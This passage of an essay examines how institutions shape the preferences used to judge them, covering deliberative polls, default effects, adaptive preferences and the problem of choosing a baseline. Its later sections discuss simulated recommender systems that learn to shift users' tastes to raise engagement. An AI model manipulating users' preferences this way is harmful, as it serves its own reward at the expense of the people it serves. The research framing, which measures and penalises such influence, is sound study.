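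Althaus's book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, quotes a far more demanding definition of informed preferences from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, under which people would know even what they would have learned by living with the consequences of each option. A quiz about politicians tests far less than this. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people who can name several foreign leaders usually know a good deal else about politics, and that scores on such quizzes match interviewers' separate ratings of how informed people are. This is a fair defence of the quiz as a measure of political knowledge, but it does not make the model's predictions a guide to what people would think of a railway after living beside it for ten years.

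The greater problem for judging an institution is that the well-informed people in the survey have lived under it too. The 54.5% figure estimates what British voters would want if they knew more but had otherwise lived in the same Britain. Ahlstrom-Vij, who proposes using such estimates to decide elections, notes that nearly all the simulations keep the parties and candidates as they were, although decades of better-informed voting would probably have changed who stood and what they offered.

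### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll gives people information instead of predicting its effect. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. Organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss the issues, and survey them again. A control group answers the same questions at the same times without joining the discussion.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025) and its partners did this with 175 Pennsylvania voters over a weekend in Philadelphia, and compared them with 502 others who did not deliberate. Suppose, with invented figures, that support for a housing proposal rose from 45% to 60% among the deliberators and from 45% to 49% in the control group. The weekend would then have raised support by 11 points, since the other 4 would probably have come anyway from the news or from answering the same questionnaire twice. With only 175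 deliberators, random sampling can shift a figure near 50% by about 7 points either way.

Treating the result as what the public would want assumes that the participants represent the public and that the weekend was a good way to inform them. Althaus doubted the second assumption because he thought being informed also requires habits of thought and background knowledge that nobody acquires in two or three days. The Pennsylvania participants rated 65 policy proposals, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, an announcement from the university's centre for research on democracy. Even 16 hours of discussion would leave about 15 minutes for each proposal.

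The changes may also fade. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up more than 500 voters about a year after a national deliberative weekend. Deliberation had only a short-term effect on their policy views but a lasting effect on how they voted, according to Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*. The researchers explain that the weekend increased people's interest in politics and their sense that their opinions mattered, which led them to follow the next campaign more closely.

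The policy views may have faded because participants reached a better-considered view and then lost it as they returned to their usual news and friends, or because they had only briefly gone along with the people in the room. A planner who wants to know what residents would think of a railway after reflection should count the view they held on Sunday evening only if the first explanation is right. The follow-up survey cannot distinguish the two. It would help to bring some participants back a year later, give them the same evidence with new companions, and see whether they return to the same view.

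A control group also can't show how far a different weekend, with a briefing written by someone else, would have changed people's opinions. If organisers randomly assigned participants to two briefings, and support for the railway ended at 62% with one and 47% with the other, they could report both figures instead of calling either one the public's considered opinion. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a deliberative poll as showing what the public would think under "stipulated good conditions", but says that people must keep questioning whether the conditions are good.

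In Pennsylvania, the sponsor was Helena, an organisation that works on global problems, and a polling firm recruited the participants, so the state government did not run a process in which voters judged state policy. But an institution can influence a deliberation without running it. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss how to regulate computer systems that make decisions about people. The proposals came from Colorado's own law. Participants could reject any of them, but their support for one legislature's proposals does not show what they would have asked for if they had not been given any.

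### People who ignore the default

People often accept whichever option they get by doing nothing, so an organisation that chooses the default can change what they appear to want. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) showed how to recover some people's preferences anyway. In its example, a company wants to use its customers' data for advertising, and 40% of customers allow it if they have to opt in, compared with 65% if they have to opt out.

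Suppose that chance decides which default each customer sees. The 40% who opt in have gone against their default, so they presumably want to share their data and would also have shared it under the other default. The 35% who opt out have gone against theirs, so they presumably want privacy either way. Together, 75% of customers would choose the same thing under both defaults, and the remaining 25% take whatever they are given. If p is the share who allow it when they must opt in, and q the share when they must opt out, then among the consistent customers the share who want to allow it is

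p / (p + 1 − q) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35), or about 53%.

The calculation requires that the default does not affect what customers want, that customers who would make the same choice under either default choose what they want, and that no customer would share their data only when sharing is not the default. It does not require observing the same customer's choice twice.

The choices of the other 25% don't show what they want, so the proportion of all customers who want to share could be anywhere from 40%, if none of them do, to 65%, if all of them do. Assuming they resemble the consistent customers would give 53%, but people who don't bother to change a setting may well differ from people who do.

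Goldin and Reck suggest checking this by changing how easy it is to choose. Suppose the company shortens its form, and 45% of customers now opt in under one default while 50% opt out under the other. The share who choose consistently has risen from 75% to 95%. The 20% who have become consistent include 5% of all customers who want to share and 15% who do not. Only a quarter of this group favours sharing, compared with just over half of those who were already consistent. Assuming that the two groups had the same preferences would have been a serious mistake. The check works only if a shorter form makes people choose more carefully without changing what they want.

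They applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that in 1998 began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan. 49.1% of employees enrolled when they had to opt in, and 85.9% when they had to opt out. So 63.2% would have made the same choice under both policies, and 77.7% of these wanted to enrol. Groups that were less swayed by the default were also keener to enrol, which suggests that the easily swayed were less keen. If employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have the same wants whether or not the default sways them, 75.0% of all employees wanted to enrol. If people follow the default because they don't care enough to change it, the estimate is 69.2%.

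Both estimates support enrolment, so an employer could reasonably act without deciding which is right. The result depends more on the assumption that no one is contrary. Without that assumption, the data rule out only figures below 35%.

Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate allows a rough check of the method, because one group of students began with neither. The formula implies that 48% of the consistent students who began with a mug or chocolate wanted the mug, compared with 56% of the group that began with neither. The groups were too small for this difference to mean much, so the check only weakly supports the method.

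The method would fail for the planner of the two districts, even though her figures look similar. Support for rail is 25% in the car district and 80% in the rail district, so the formula would classify 45% of people as consistent and put support for rail among them at 56%. But living in a district has changed how the other 55% rank cars and trains, rather than just leading them to accept a default, so they have no fixed underlying preference for an economist to recover. The formula gives an answer either way, and she could not tell from the two percentages that it was the wrong one to use.

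### Learning how tastes change

To help in her case, a model has to predict how preferences change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built such a model for recommenders, so that designers could estimate, before anyone used a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

The researchers represented a user's tastes at each moment by an arrow u, and each item by an arrow x. An item's value to the user is the product of the two, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At each step the recommender offers a selection, the user chooses an item, and her tastes may shift. The researchers trained a model on records of what users were offered and what they chose. It estimates a user's tastes from her history so far and uses them to predict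 her next choice. It is trained by comparing its predictions with the users' choices. To test a new recommender, one lets it make offers to the model, which simulates a choice and updates its estimate of the user's tastes after each offer.

The researchers then needed a standard for deciding which changes in taste were worrying. They used two baselines, the user's initial preferences and what they called "natural preference shifts", meaning how her tastes would have developed if she had seen random items. They would have liked to know how her tastes would change if she could see and take in everything available. Since nobody can do this, they used random selections as an approximation that at least removes the recommender's control.

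They trained some recommenders to maximise the value of the items users chose, judged by users' tastes at the time. They trained others with a penalty, so that each chosen item earned the sum of its values by three sets of tastes:

current tastes + initial tastes + tastes under random recommendations.

All the users were simulated. The training and validation data contained 10,000 trajectories, each ten steps long. The simulated users moved towards tastes that they expected their feed to satisfy. Certain tastes made their choices more predictable, so a recommender could gain by pushing them towards those tastes. The results below are totals over a series of recommendations, averaged over 1,000 simulated series.

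| Tastes used to judge the items | Trained for the next choice only | Trained for the long run | Trained for the long run with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned for the long run got the most engagement. But the items it led people to choose scored slightly below zero when judged by their initial tastes, and lower still by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised both of the other scores a great deal. This shows that a system can be trained to take a baseline into account with a moderate loss of engagement. It isn't evidence that either baseline is the right one, since the researchers trained the system on the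 same standards they used to judge it.

The random baseline is also not fully neutral, because the random recommender shows items in the proportions in which they exist. Whoever fills the catalogue therefore influences which tastes count as natural. In the simulation, the items were spread evenly over all possible tastes. But if nine in ten videos on a real platform were about cars, a random feed would be mostly about cars, and a growing love of cars would count as natural.

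The table describes an ideal case in which the researchers knew exactly how their simulated users' tastes change. When they used the learned model instead, it still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score. Judged by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations, that score was estimated at 2.05 when it was actually −1.09. A designer using the model would have chosen correctly between the two recommenders, but would have wrongly concluded that the unpenalised one did some good.

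All of these estimates rely on an assumed choice model, a rule for how tastes lead to choices. The researchers thought this almost unavoidable, since nobody observes tastes directly and different tastes can produce the same choices. If a man clicks on a video about trains, he may like trains, or he may click on whatever is at the top of the page. The method performed nearly as well with a slightly wrong choice model, but more serious errors made it worse. Poor predictions of people's choices can reveal some of these errors, but not those that leave the predictions unchanged.

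### What would this user have wanted?

Predicting how a person's tastes will develop from today is easier than estimating what they would be now if she had used a different recommender from the start. The old recommender may already have pushed her tastes to an extreme, and a forecast from today would use those altered tastes as its starting point. Carroll and colleagues therefore also tried what they called turning back time. One model estimates a user's initial tastes from her later choices, and another simulates how those tastes would have developed under the other recommender.

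Of these methods, this one comes closest to estimating a particular person's counterfactual preferences. It worked in the simulation, but somewhat less well than the forecasts did. The first model recovers only a rough picture of the user's initial tastes and loses whatever else about her would have affected how they changed. The second has to predict her reactions to a recommender she did not use.

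The test was also easier than a real application would be. About 40% of the selections in the training data were exactly what the random recommender would have shown, so the model was trained on many examples of the condition it had to simulate. Real platforms seldom show people random items. Also, a user's "initial" tastes are those she had when she joined. If she had already spent years on a rival platform with a similar algorithm, estimating her initial tastes on this one would not remove the rival's influence.

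### Real people and language models

Researchers have since tested how well models track real people's changing choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many children depended on them. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks.

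The researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices and tested it on later ones. The models generally became less accurate over time for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both changed a lot. The participants were not using a recommender, so the study doesn't test whether anyone can predict a recommender's influence. But it does show that a model of a real person's preferences can go out of date within days. Reconstructing what someone would have wanted after ten years in another district would be much harder.

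Some researchers hope to have language models answer survey questions in place of people. Keswani and colleagues tried something similar when they trained the language model GPT-2 on half of the participants' pooled answers and had it predict the rest. It made more errors than the small models that were each trained on one person's answers, apparently because it had learned how people in general choose. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current models, so this result is weak evidence of how well a newer model would do.

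A language model could reproduce every real survey answer and still be an unreliable guide to what people would have wanted under other conditions. Suppose a planner asks the model to answer as a resident of her car district who had grown up in the rail district. The model could imitate people who live in rail districts, but they may have moved there because they already liked trains. A better test would be whether the model can predict the results of experiments that could not have been in its training data, such as a lottery that assigned people to the two districts. If it predicted many such results correctly, the planner would have some reason to trust its answers about a district that nobody had built.

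### Answers that change on their own

Keswani and colleagues repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session. Even without an institution influencing them, participants changed their answers to these about 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice was hard.

Such instability can look like a difference in what people want. Suppose that 80% of both well-informed and poorly informed voters favour a policy, but 5% of the first group and 20% of the second mistakenly give the opposite of their real view. A survey will find 77% support among the well-informed and 68% among the others. A regression would treat the 9-point gap as an effect of information on preferences, even though the two groups want the same thing. In Goldin and Reck's method, a customer who ticks the wrong box counts as someone who deliberately rejected the default. A deliberative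 poll is partly protected because its control group also makes mistakes, but discussion may make people answer more carefully without changing what they want.

Researchers can measure instability by asking the same question twice, but they also have to interpret it. Many of the more consistent participants in the kidney study relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide to what they want, or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation fits an individual, and need to ask people for their reasons.

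### Norma and the money

Choices can also mislead when people care about having to choose. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) gives the example of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing, so she always divides it equally. But she would rather somebody else gave her all of it without asking her. A planner who studied her choices would conclude that she prefers equal shares, and would make her worse off by imposing them.

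Asking Norma whether she wants to hand over the decision doesn't help. If she handed it to someone who was sure to give her everything, she would still feel responsible, so she would keep the decision and divide the money equally. When Norma chooses, the outcome includes her guilt, but when a planner chooses for her, it may not. Bernheim and colleagues call this the non-comparability problem.

They also state the problem formally. Let U(X, x) be how well off someone is when she chooses x from a set of options X. Now add any amount W(X) that depends only on which options she had:

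U(X, x) + W(X).

Since W(X) is the same for every option in the set, adding it never changes which one she picks. Her choices are therefore consistent with her loving the freedom to choose, hating it or not caring about it. If the planner built a district with both good roads and good trains, she could observe how each resident travelled, but she wouldn't learn from this how much they valued having both, or whether some would have been happier with only the railway and no decision to make.

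This matters most for methods that rely on what people choose, such as Goldin and Reck's pension study and Carroll and colleagues' recommender. Knowing that about 70 or 75% of employees wanted to enrol does not show whether they would want their employer to make enrolment compulsory. In surveys by Bernheim and colleagues, people expected that measures such as higher penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early would benefit them more if taking part was voluntary. With opinion surveys and deliberative polls, researchers can at least ask people directly whether they want a choice.

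Bernheim and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of evidence. They ask people what they expect to feel with each option, such as guilt or satisfaction with the money, and use people's choices to estimate how much each feeling matters to them. In an online experiment, participants divided money with a partner, or a computer did it for them. By this measure, people were better off with any given division when the computer had chosen it, and the difference was larger for less equal divisions. Studying only their choices would therefore have exaggerated how much they wanted equal shares.

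The planner can use the method to estimate how residents would feel about a decision she makes for them, but it gives those feelings the weight that people give them now. If Norma's school taught her to feel guilty about keeping money, the method can estimate how much that guilt matters to her, but not how much it would have mattered if she had gone to another school.

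## Is the missing baseline the central unsolved problem for preference-based design?

The difficulty with Norma's guilt arises whenever an institution has helped to form the wants by which people judge it, and it leads to a general argument about preference-based design:

1. Preference-based design scores a rule, policy or system by how well it satisfies the preferences of the people it affects.
2. Institutions help to form those preferences.
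3. A design can therefore score well by changing what people want, even if it gives them little that they would otherwise have valued.
4. To avoid rewarding this, the score has to use preferences that the design cannot change.
5. Nobody has found a way of choosing those preferences that most theorists accept.

Premise 5 still allows for candidate baselines. Prior wants and wants under a fixed default both satisfy premise 4, but they can disagree. How much this matters depends on how much the design changes what people want. If 70 of every 100 passengers prefer a new bus timetable, and using it changes the minds of two of them, a majority prefers it under every baseline. A school or a street plan can change what people want far more than that.

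Anyone who designs by preferences has to deal with how wants form, how to get people to report them, and how to combine the reports into a decision. Most of the formal work has been on combining them, which economists call aggregation, at least since Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. But a better voting rule would not help the planner of the two districts. She has only two options, cars and rail, and the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one more vote break a tie. Majority rule would still pick whichever option her residents have lived with.

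More honest reporting would not help her either, because her residents are already telling the truth. A secret ballot protects people who feel pressure to misstate what they want, but the driver who has come to love driving feels no such pressure.

The same three tasks arise in training AI assistants on people's ratings. Raters tend to favour long and confident answers, which distorts their reports. They also disagree, so the developer has to combine their ratings by some rule, even if nobody deliberately chose it. Even if both problems were corrected, years of using assistants might still have changed what the raters like.

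The missing baseline is central in that progress on reporting and aggregation cannot make up for it. It is not the only central problem, because Arrow's theorem would still hold even if everybody agreed on which wants should count.

### Does law change only what people believe?

The most direct reply is to deny premise 2. Seat-belt use in America rose from 10% to more than 50% after states began to require it, although the authorities rarely caught or punished offenders. Some legal scholars infer from this that laws can change what people value. As Arlen and Kornhauser argue in *Does the Law Change Preferences?*, the usual explanations of such cases do not support this conclusion.

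They separate a person's beliefs about an action from her "criteria of evaluation", the considerations she cares about when ranking actions. Suppose a country bans bribery, and two businesswomen, Hui and Janice, are both sure that nobody would catch them. Hui cares about her career and about not harming others. The ban persuades her that bribery does serious harm, so she stops. Janice, who cares only about her career, may also come to believe that bribery is harmful, but she carries on. The ban stopped Hui by changing her beliefs, since she already cared about not harming others. If it had changed what people value, it should have made Janice care about others too.

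Arlen and Kornhauser treat social norms in the same way. A law may teach people that others will think badly of them for breaking it, but this influences only people who already care what others think. The legal scholar Robert Cooter had gone further, arguing that selfish people would acquire real moral values to win the trust of business partners. That follows only if nobody can fake such values. Otherwise Janice can obey whichever laws her partners are likely to check without changing her values.

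This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that passing a statute quickly changes people's deepest wants, but a much weaker reply to the argument about baselines. Arlen and Kornhauser confine their claim to the short run, and they accept that enforcing laws against discrimination may lead children to make friends across racial lines and grow up with attitudes different from their parents'. They add that even this might change only whom people see as outsiders, and leave intact a deeper tendency to distrust outsiders. But schools and street plans work mostly through upbringing and habit, so the concession covers many of the institutions for which the baseline matters most.

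Changes in belief also cause trouble for a planner. Suppose a government bans a harmless plant, and Hui, trusting the government, comes to believe the plant is harmful and no longer wants it in her garden. Her criteria haven't changed, but she would now say in a survey that she supports the ban. To keep the government from benefiting from its own mistake, the planner would have to ask what Hui would want if she knew the truth, which brings back an idealised baseline and the questions about what counts as being informed.

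### Can improvements run in circles?

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker accepts that people's wants depend on what they have lived with, but he thinks these wants usually change in an orderly enough way for welfare economics to remain workable. He compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. The rod could still be useful if one knew how its length changed.

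*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2013) uses "adaptive" in a different sense from Elster's, to mean that wants shift in favour of whatever a person currently has. If someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after moving there. Elster's imaginary traveller, who longs for London in Paris and for Paris in London, violates this condition and could keep "improving" his situation for ever by travelling back and forth.

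Now suppose that a person makes a series of changes, each of which she prefers at the time, and gets used to each before making the next. Could she end up back where she started? A short proof shows why she could not, if one assumes that satisfaction is measurable. Let U(*x*; *q*) be how well option *x* satisfies preferences *q*, and let ρ(*x*) be the preferences she acquires by living with *x*. Assume that every option satisfies her best once she is used to it. Then if she moves from *x*₀ to *x*₁ and later to *x*₂,

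U(*x*₀; ρ(*x*₀)) < U(*x*₁; ρ(*x*₀)) ≤ U(*x*₁; ρ(*x*₁)) < U(*x*₂; ρ(*x*₁)) ≤ U(*x*₂; ρ(*x*₂)).

Each "<" is a move she chose because she liked the new option better, and each "≤" is a period of getting used to it. The values might be 10, 12, 13, 15 and 16. Since they never fall and every move raises them, she can't return to *x*₀, which had the lowest value.

The proof depends on comparing how satisfied she is with one set of preferences and how satisfied she is with another. Critics of preference-based design dispute that comparison because it counts making people content as an improvement. Von Weizsäcker therefore also has a version that uses only rankings, but his example with three options shows that it needs extra assumptions.

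| What she is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

She moves from A to B and, once there, still prefers B to A. The same is true of her moves from B to C and from C to A. Her preferences favour the status quo in the required sense, but three improvements have brought her back to A. Von Weizsäcker rules out such cases by assuming, roughly, that options vary continuously, that more of every good is better, and that preferences are regular in certain technical ways. He then proves that a series of improvements never returns to its starting point.

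If people's long-run choices also do not depend on the tastes they began with, there is a single long-run ranking V. V ranks option *y* above *x* exactly when some series of improvements leads from *x* to *y*. What a person consumed last year cannot change V, so within the model, V is an uninfluenceable standard.

The theory might help with the two districts. The 55 residents who prefer whichever district they live in would refuse to swap in either direction. But perhaps those in the car district would welcome a tram line, then more frequent trams, then a park in place of a car park, until they were living in something like the rail district. If no similar series of welcome changes led from the rail district to the car district, the rail district would rank higher.

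Smoking shows the problem with trusting such a series. Someone may enjoy a first cigarette, get used to smoking, and prefer each new level of smoking to the last. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg argues that wants for tobacco and alcohol adapt as the theory requires, but that people might well refuse to start if they could see the whole path. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people generally prefer a path of improvements to staying where they are, which Vanberg finds plausible for learning the piano but much less so for drinking.

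He also worries about how a government could use V. If V ranks the end of a path above the beginning, an official might skip the steps and force people straight to the end, as a parent forces a child to practise. Von Weizsäcker's emphasis on freedom suggests that he would not want this, but the ranking doesn't rule it out.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), von Weizsäcker argued that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if wants adapt in this way. He concluded that welfare economics is possible wherever institutions are reasonably stable. Vanberg replied that other theories of behaviour could also explain stability. A more basic limit is that the 2013 model covers only the influence of a person's own past consumption. A school or an advertiser may change how her tastes respond to what she consumes, which would also change V. One would then have to say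 which schooling to assume for V.

### Is it acceptable to shape wants deliberately?

Another response is to reject premise 4 and let the state change what people want when the change would make them better off. In *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law*, Porat imagines a country whose people love sweet, unhealthy food. The state could supply as much of it as they want, or it could first get them to like other food and then supply that. The second option would leave them healthier and free the resources now used to make the sweet food.

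Porat points out that law and social arrangements shape people's preferences from birth, whether or not anyone intends it. If this is unavoidable, he argues, it may be better for the state to shape them openly, where the public and the courts can examine what it does. He takes seriously the objections that people may have a right to form their own preferences, even when they do it badly, and that officials could abuse the power to shape preferences or use it to benefit a fast-food company. He thinks these objections are weaker in some kinds of cases than in others.

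It is harder to know whether a change was for the better. Porat's example is persuasive largely because readers already value health. If satisfaction were the only test, the state should teach people to want whatever is cheapest. Suppose a concert costs $50 per person and a game of cards costs $1. With $1,000, a state can satisfy 20 people who love concerts or 1,000 who love cards, so under that test it should discourage people from loving concerts. Porat observes that very few people would want the state to change anyone's sexual orientation, even if no individual ended up worse off. That judgment needs some standard besides how satisfied people are afterwards.

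Some deliberate shaping of preferences needs no such standard. A man who wishes he didn't crave sugar, and would be glad afterwards to have lost the craving, approves of the change under both his old and his new preferences. The dispute is about cases where the two conflict.

### Judging by opportunity

Several theorists avoid the problem by dropping premise 1 and judging institutions by something other than satisfied preferences. The economist Robert Sugden proposes judging them by opportunity. He argues that being able to do more things is in a person's interest whatever she turns out to want, so the measure works even if her wants are unstable or inconsistent. By this measure, the district with one bus a day serves its residents less well than an otherwise identical district with ten, however content they are, because they can do less.

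The economist Christian Schubert objected that Sugden's standard assumes that people who are unsure what they will want in the future reject every form of self-constraint. Many people instead choose to constrain themselves, by putting savings where they can't easily reach them or deleting an app because they know they will open it. If a person can reasonably want fewer options, somebody has to decide which of her wants to follow when she locks a savings account in January and wants the money in June.

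The standard also gives no answer when neither set of options contains the other. Some drives are possible only in the car district, and some train journeys only in the rail district. Counting the options would settle the comparison only if we knew what counts as a separate option. Ten roads to the same supermarket seem worth less than one road to the supermarket and one to the sea, but that judgment relies on what people usually want.

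In 1979 the economist David Kreps suggested a more precise way to value options. His method scores the best option available to a person under each taste she might develop, then averages those scores, weighted by the probability of each taste. Suppose, with invented scores, that a rail district is worth 10 to someone who comes to love trains and 2 to someone who comes to love cars, while a mixed district is worth 7 to both. If the two tastes are equally likely, the rail district averages 6 and the mixed district scores higher. If the chance of loving trains is 80%, the rail district averages 8.4 and scores higher than the mixed district's 7. But the chance is 80% partly because people who live with trains come to like them. Kreps's method gives a sensible reason to keep options open, but it still needs a baseline for the probabilities.

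### Judging by a public list of goods

One can also judge institutions by whether people have certain things that matter in almost any life. Nussbaum's version lists capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, such as living in good health or taking part in politics. A planner could then ask whether a seventy-year-old without a car can get to a hospital, and the answer would not depend on how content that person is.

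Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, comes to favour a list because people's preferences can change. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, become a successful banker and lose his interest in art. Voorhoeve measures Paul's view of each life, including the preferences he would have in it, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Paul now rates staying a struggling artist at 0.8, meaning he would accept it in place of a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. He rates being a successful banker with a banker's tastes at 0.3, but if he became that banker, he might rate the same life at 1.

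Paul, an artist, would be badly off as a banker by his present preferences, but he could not be better off by the preferences he would later have. Using the later preferences ignores his interest, as an artist, in what sort of person he becomes, while using the present ones means telling a contented banker that his life is poor by the values of someone he no longer resembles. Voorhoeve concludes that this is a serious drawback of any measure based on satisfied preferences. He suggests a list of goods that people with many different ideas of a good life can recognise as valuable.

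A list of goods does avoid the baseline for questions such as the one about the hospital, but it requires some theory of what is good for people, which preference-based design was meant to do without. The baseline problem returns when goods conflict. If rail gives cleaner air and cars give more freedom to travel at night, the planner has to decide how much weight to give each. She could take the weights from a philosopher or from residents, but the residents' weights will depend on where they have lived. Institutional influence may also affect which goods are on the list. If a church has run every school in a country for two centuries, its citizens may have fairly similar ideas of a good life, and they may all recognise a good that people elsewhere would not.

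### Letting people choose the rules

The economist Viktor Vanberg, following James Buchanan, judges rules by whether the people who live under them would voluntarily agree to them, and does not try to score the outcomes. Christoph Vanberg explains that this "choice individualism" leaves the decision to the person, so it does not need a single correct ranking of what is good for her. She can choose only by the preferences she has at the time, which is acceptable on this view as long as her choice is voluntary and informed.

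This approach does not address which district is better, so it needs no baseline for that question. It still needs a rule for who must agree, and when. People who plan to move in would choose cars, while people who have lived with rail for ten years would keep it. If changing the rules requires everyone's agreement, the existing rules will usually stay, including those that people accept because they grew up with them.

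Telling people how a choice was arranged may not be enough to make their decision independent of the arrangement. In a 2013 study by Scott Halpern and colleagues, patients with terminal illnesses completed forms about their future care. When the form had comfort care already ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 43% when the form had life-prolonging treatment ticked. The researchers then told the patients what they had done and let them change their answers. Only two of 132 did. Perhaps many had no settled preference and were content with either. But a hospital that wanted more patients to consent to one kind of care could have achieved this by ticking a box in advance, and nearly all of them would have kept their answers after learning what it had done.

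### Scoring a society's power to achieve any goal

The essay *Agency* tries to make the score independent of what people happen to want by including everything they might want. It scores the whole society, after rejecting a separate score for each person based on how many goals she could achieve. Separate scores fail because people get in each other's way. For example, whether a driver can take the last parking space depends on whether anyone else is after it.

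Imagine giving each person a goal, and let γ be the complete list of who wants what. Everyone then does the best they can for their own goal, given what the others are doing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Multiply together each person's chance of success, so that the result is zero if anyone is certain to fail. Then repeat this for every possible list of goals and add up the results:

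K = sum over γ of the product over people *i* of P(*gᵢ* | σ\*(γ)),

where *gᵢ* is person *i*'s goal and σ\*(γ) is what everyone does in equilibrium.

Two commuters might each want to get to work by car or by train, and they never obstruct each other. In the car district, each has a 90% chance of succeeding by car and a 20% chance by train. In the rail district, the chances are 30% and 90%. Adding up the scores for the four possible combinations of goals gives 1.21 for the car district and 1.44 for the rail district. Because K counts every combination equally, whatever people actually want, it does avoid the need for a baseline, and the planner can't improve either figure by making people fonder of cars or trains.

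The weakness is in the list of goals. Suppose someone points out that going by motorcycle is different from going by car, and that both have the same chances of success. Each commuter now has three possible goals, which makes nine combinations. The car district scores 4.00 and the rail district 2.25, which reverses the verdict although nothing about the districts has changed. Giving more weight to likely goals could correct this, but people's likely goals depend on where they live, so the weights would need a baseline. The essay acknowledges that nobody could compute K for a real society and presents it as a target for studying very simple ones. Even there, the formula is incomplete if a game has more than one equilibrium, as traffic often does.

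### AI systems that change the people they serve

Designers of AI systems must state a goal precisely, which makes it easier to see what each possible standard would reward. The usual methods treat people's preferences as fixed. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024 that this assumption can lead to rewarding a system for influencing users in ways they may not want.

An invented example shows how several of the eight goals would work. A woman with two free evenings values an evening's walk at 6 and an evening of videos at 4. A recommender can leave her alone, and she walks on both evenings. Or it can get her to watch videos on both, and by the second evening she values videos at 9 and a walk at 2.

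| Whose wants set the score | Leave her alone | Change her |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each evening, as they are at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Those she ends up with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Those she began with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

A system with either of the first two goals will change her, and one with the third will not. A system that considers only the present evening will not change her either, because 6 is more than 4, unless the videos are also the most attractive choice on the first evening.

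If we replace "walk" with "television" and "videos" with "playing the piano", the figures stay the same, but many people would now want the system to change her. No rule that uses only these numbers can allow the piano without also allowing the videos. One of the eight goals avoids this problem by using whichever wants the designer considers correct, but that is choosing a baseline. Carroll and colleagues concluded that each of the eight either risked harmful influence or was too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

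Limiting influence is a more modest aim than finding the right goal for it. Kanwal and Tran's constructive alignment caps how far a system may move people's expected preferences from a baseline, so the influence it permits depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose the planner of the two districts may shift support for rail by at most 30 points. If the baseline is support before she built, she can build for cars, which lowers it by 20 points, but not for rail, which raises it by 35. If the baseline is support after living with rail, she can build for rail, which leaves it unchanged, but not for cars, which lowers it by 55. A tight cap limits the damage from choosing a poor baseline, but it can also rule out good schools, because they change preferences too.

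Economists might instead treat manipulation as an externality, a harm that whoever causes it does not pay for. A factory that has to pay for the harm its smoke does has a reason to emit less, and a platform could similarly pay for the harm it does by changing its users. But the size of the payment depends on which of the user's wants are used to calculate it. By the wants the woman began with, the recommender has left her worse off by 4, the difference between 12 and 8. If the calculation uses the wants she ends up with, two evenings of walking would have been worth only 4 to her and the videos are worth 18, so she is better off by 14 and the platform might be due a subsidy.

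### Accepting only what every baseline supports

A planner who can't justify one baseline can look for conclusions that all the reasonable baselines support. She ranks one design above another only if it does better by every set of wants she has reason to consider, and otherwise calls the comparison undecided.

This does not settle the original example, because rail wins only when judged by what residents would want after living with rail. But suppose 55 of the 100 residents had favoured rail before building, 52 would favour it after living with cars, and 80 after living with rail. Rail would then have a majority under all three baselines, and the planner could choose it without deciding which baseline is right.

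If living with a design never turns anyone against it, 52 people would prefer rail and 20 would prefer cars wherever they lived, while 28 would adapt to whatever they got. The planner could change the minds of only those 28, too few to alter the outcome. In the original example she could change the minds of 55, enough to decide it.

People who disagree about baselines can still use the method together. Someone who trusts only prior wants and someone who trusts only experience would both accept rail in the second case. The method also gives the planner no credit for creating support that would not otherwise exist.

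The verdicts still depend on which baselines count as reasonable. Adding a baseline can remove verdicts but not create them, so a planner who wants more discretion has a reason to add as many as possible, and one who wants a particular verdict has a reason to leave out any that would remove it. In the district with one bus a day, a planner who counts the wants of people who have lived there as a reasonable baseline can no longer say even that rail is better than one bus a day.

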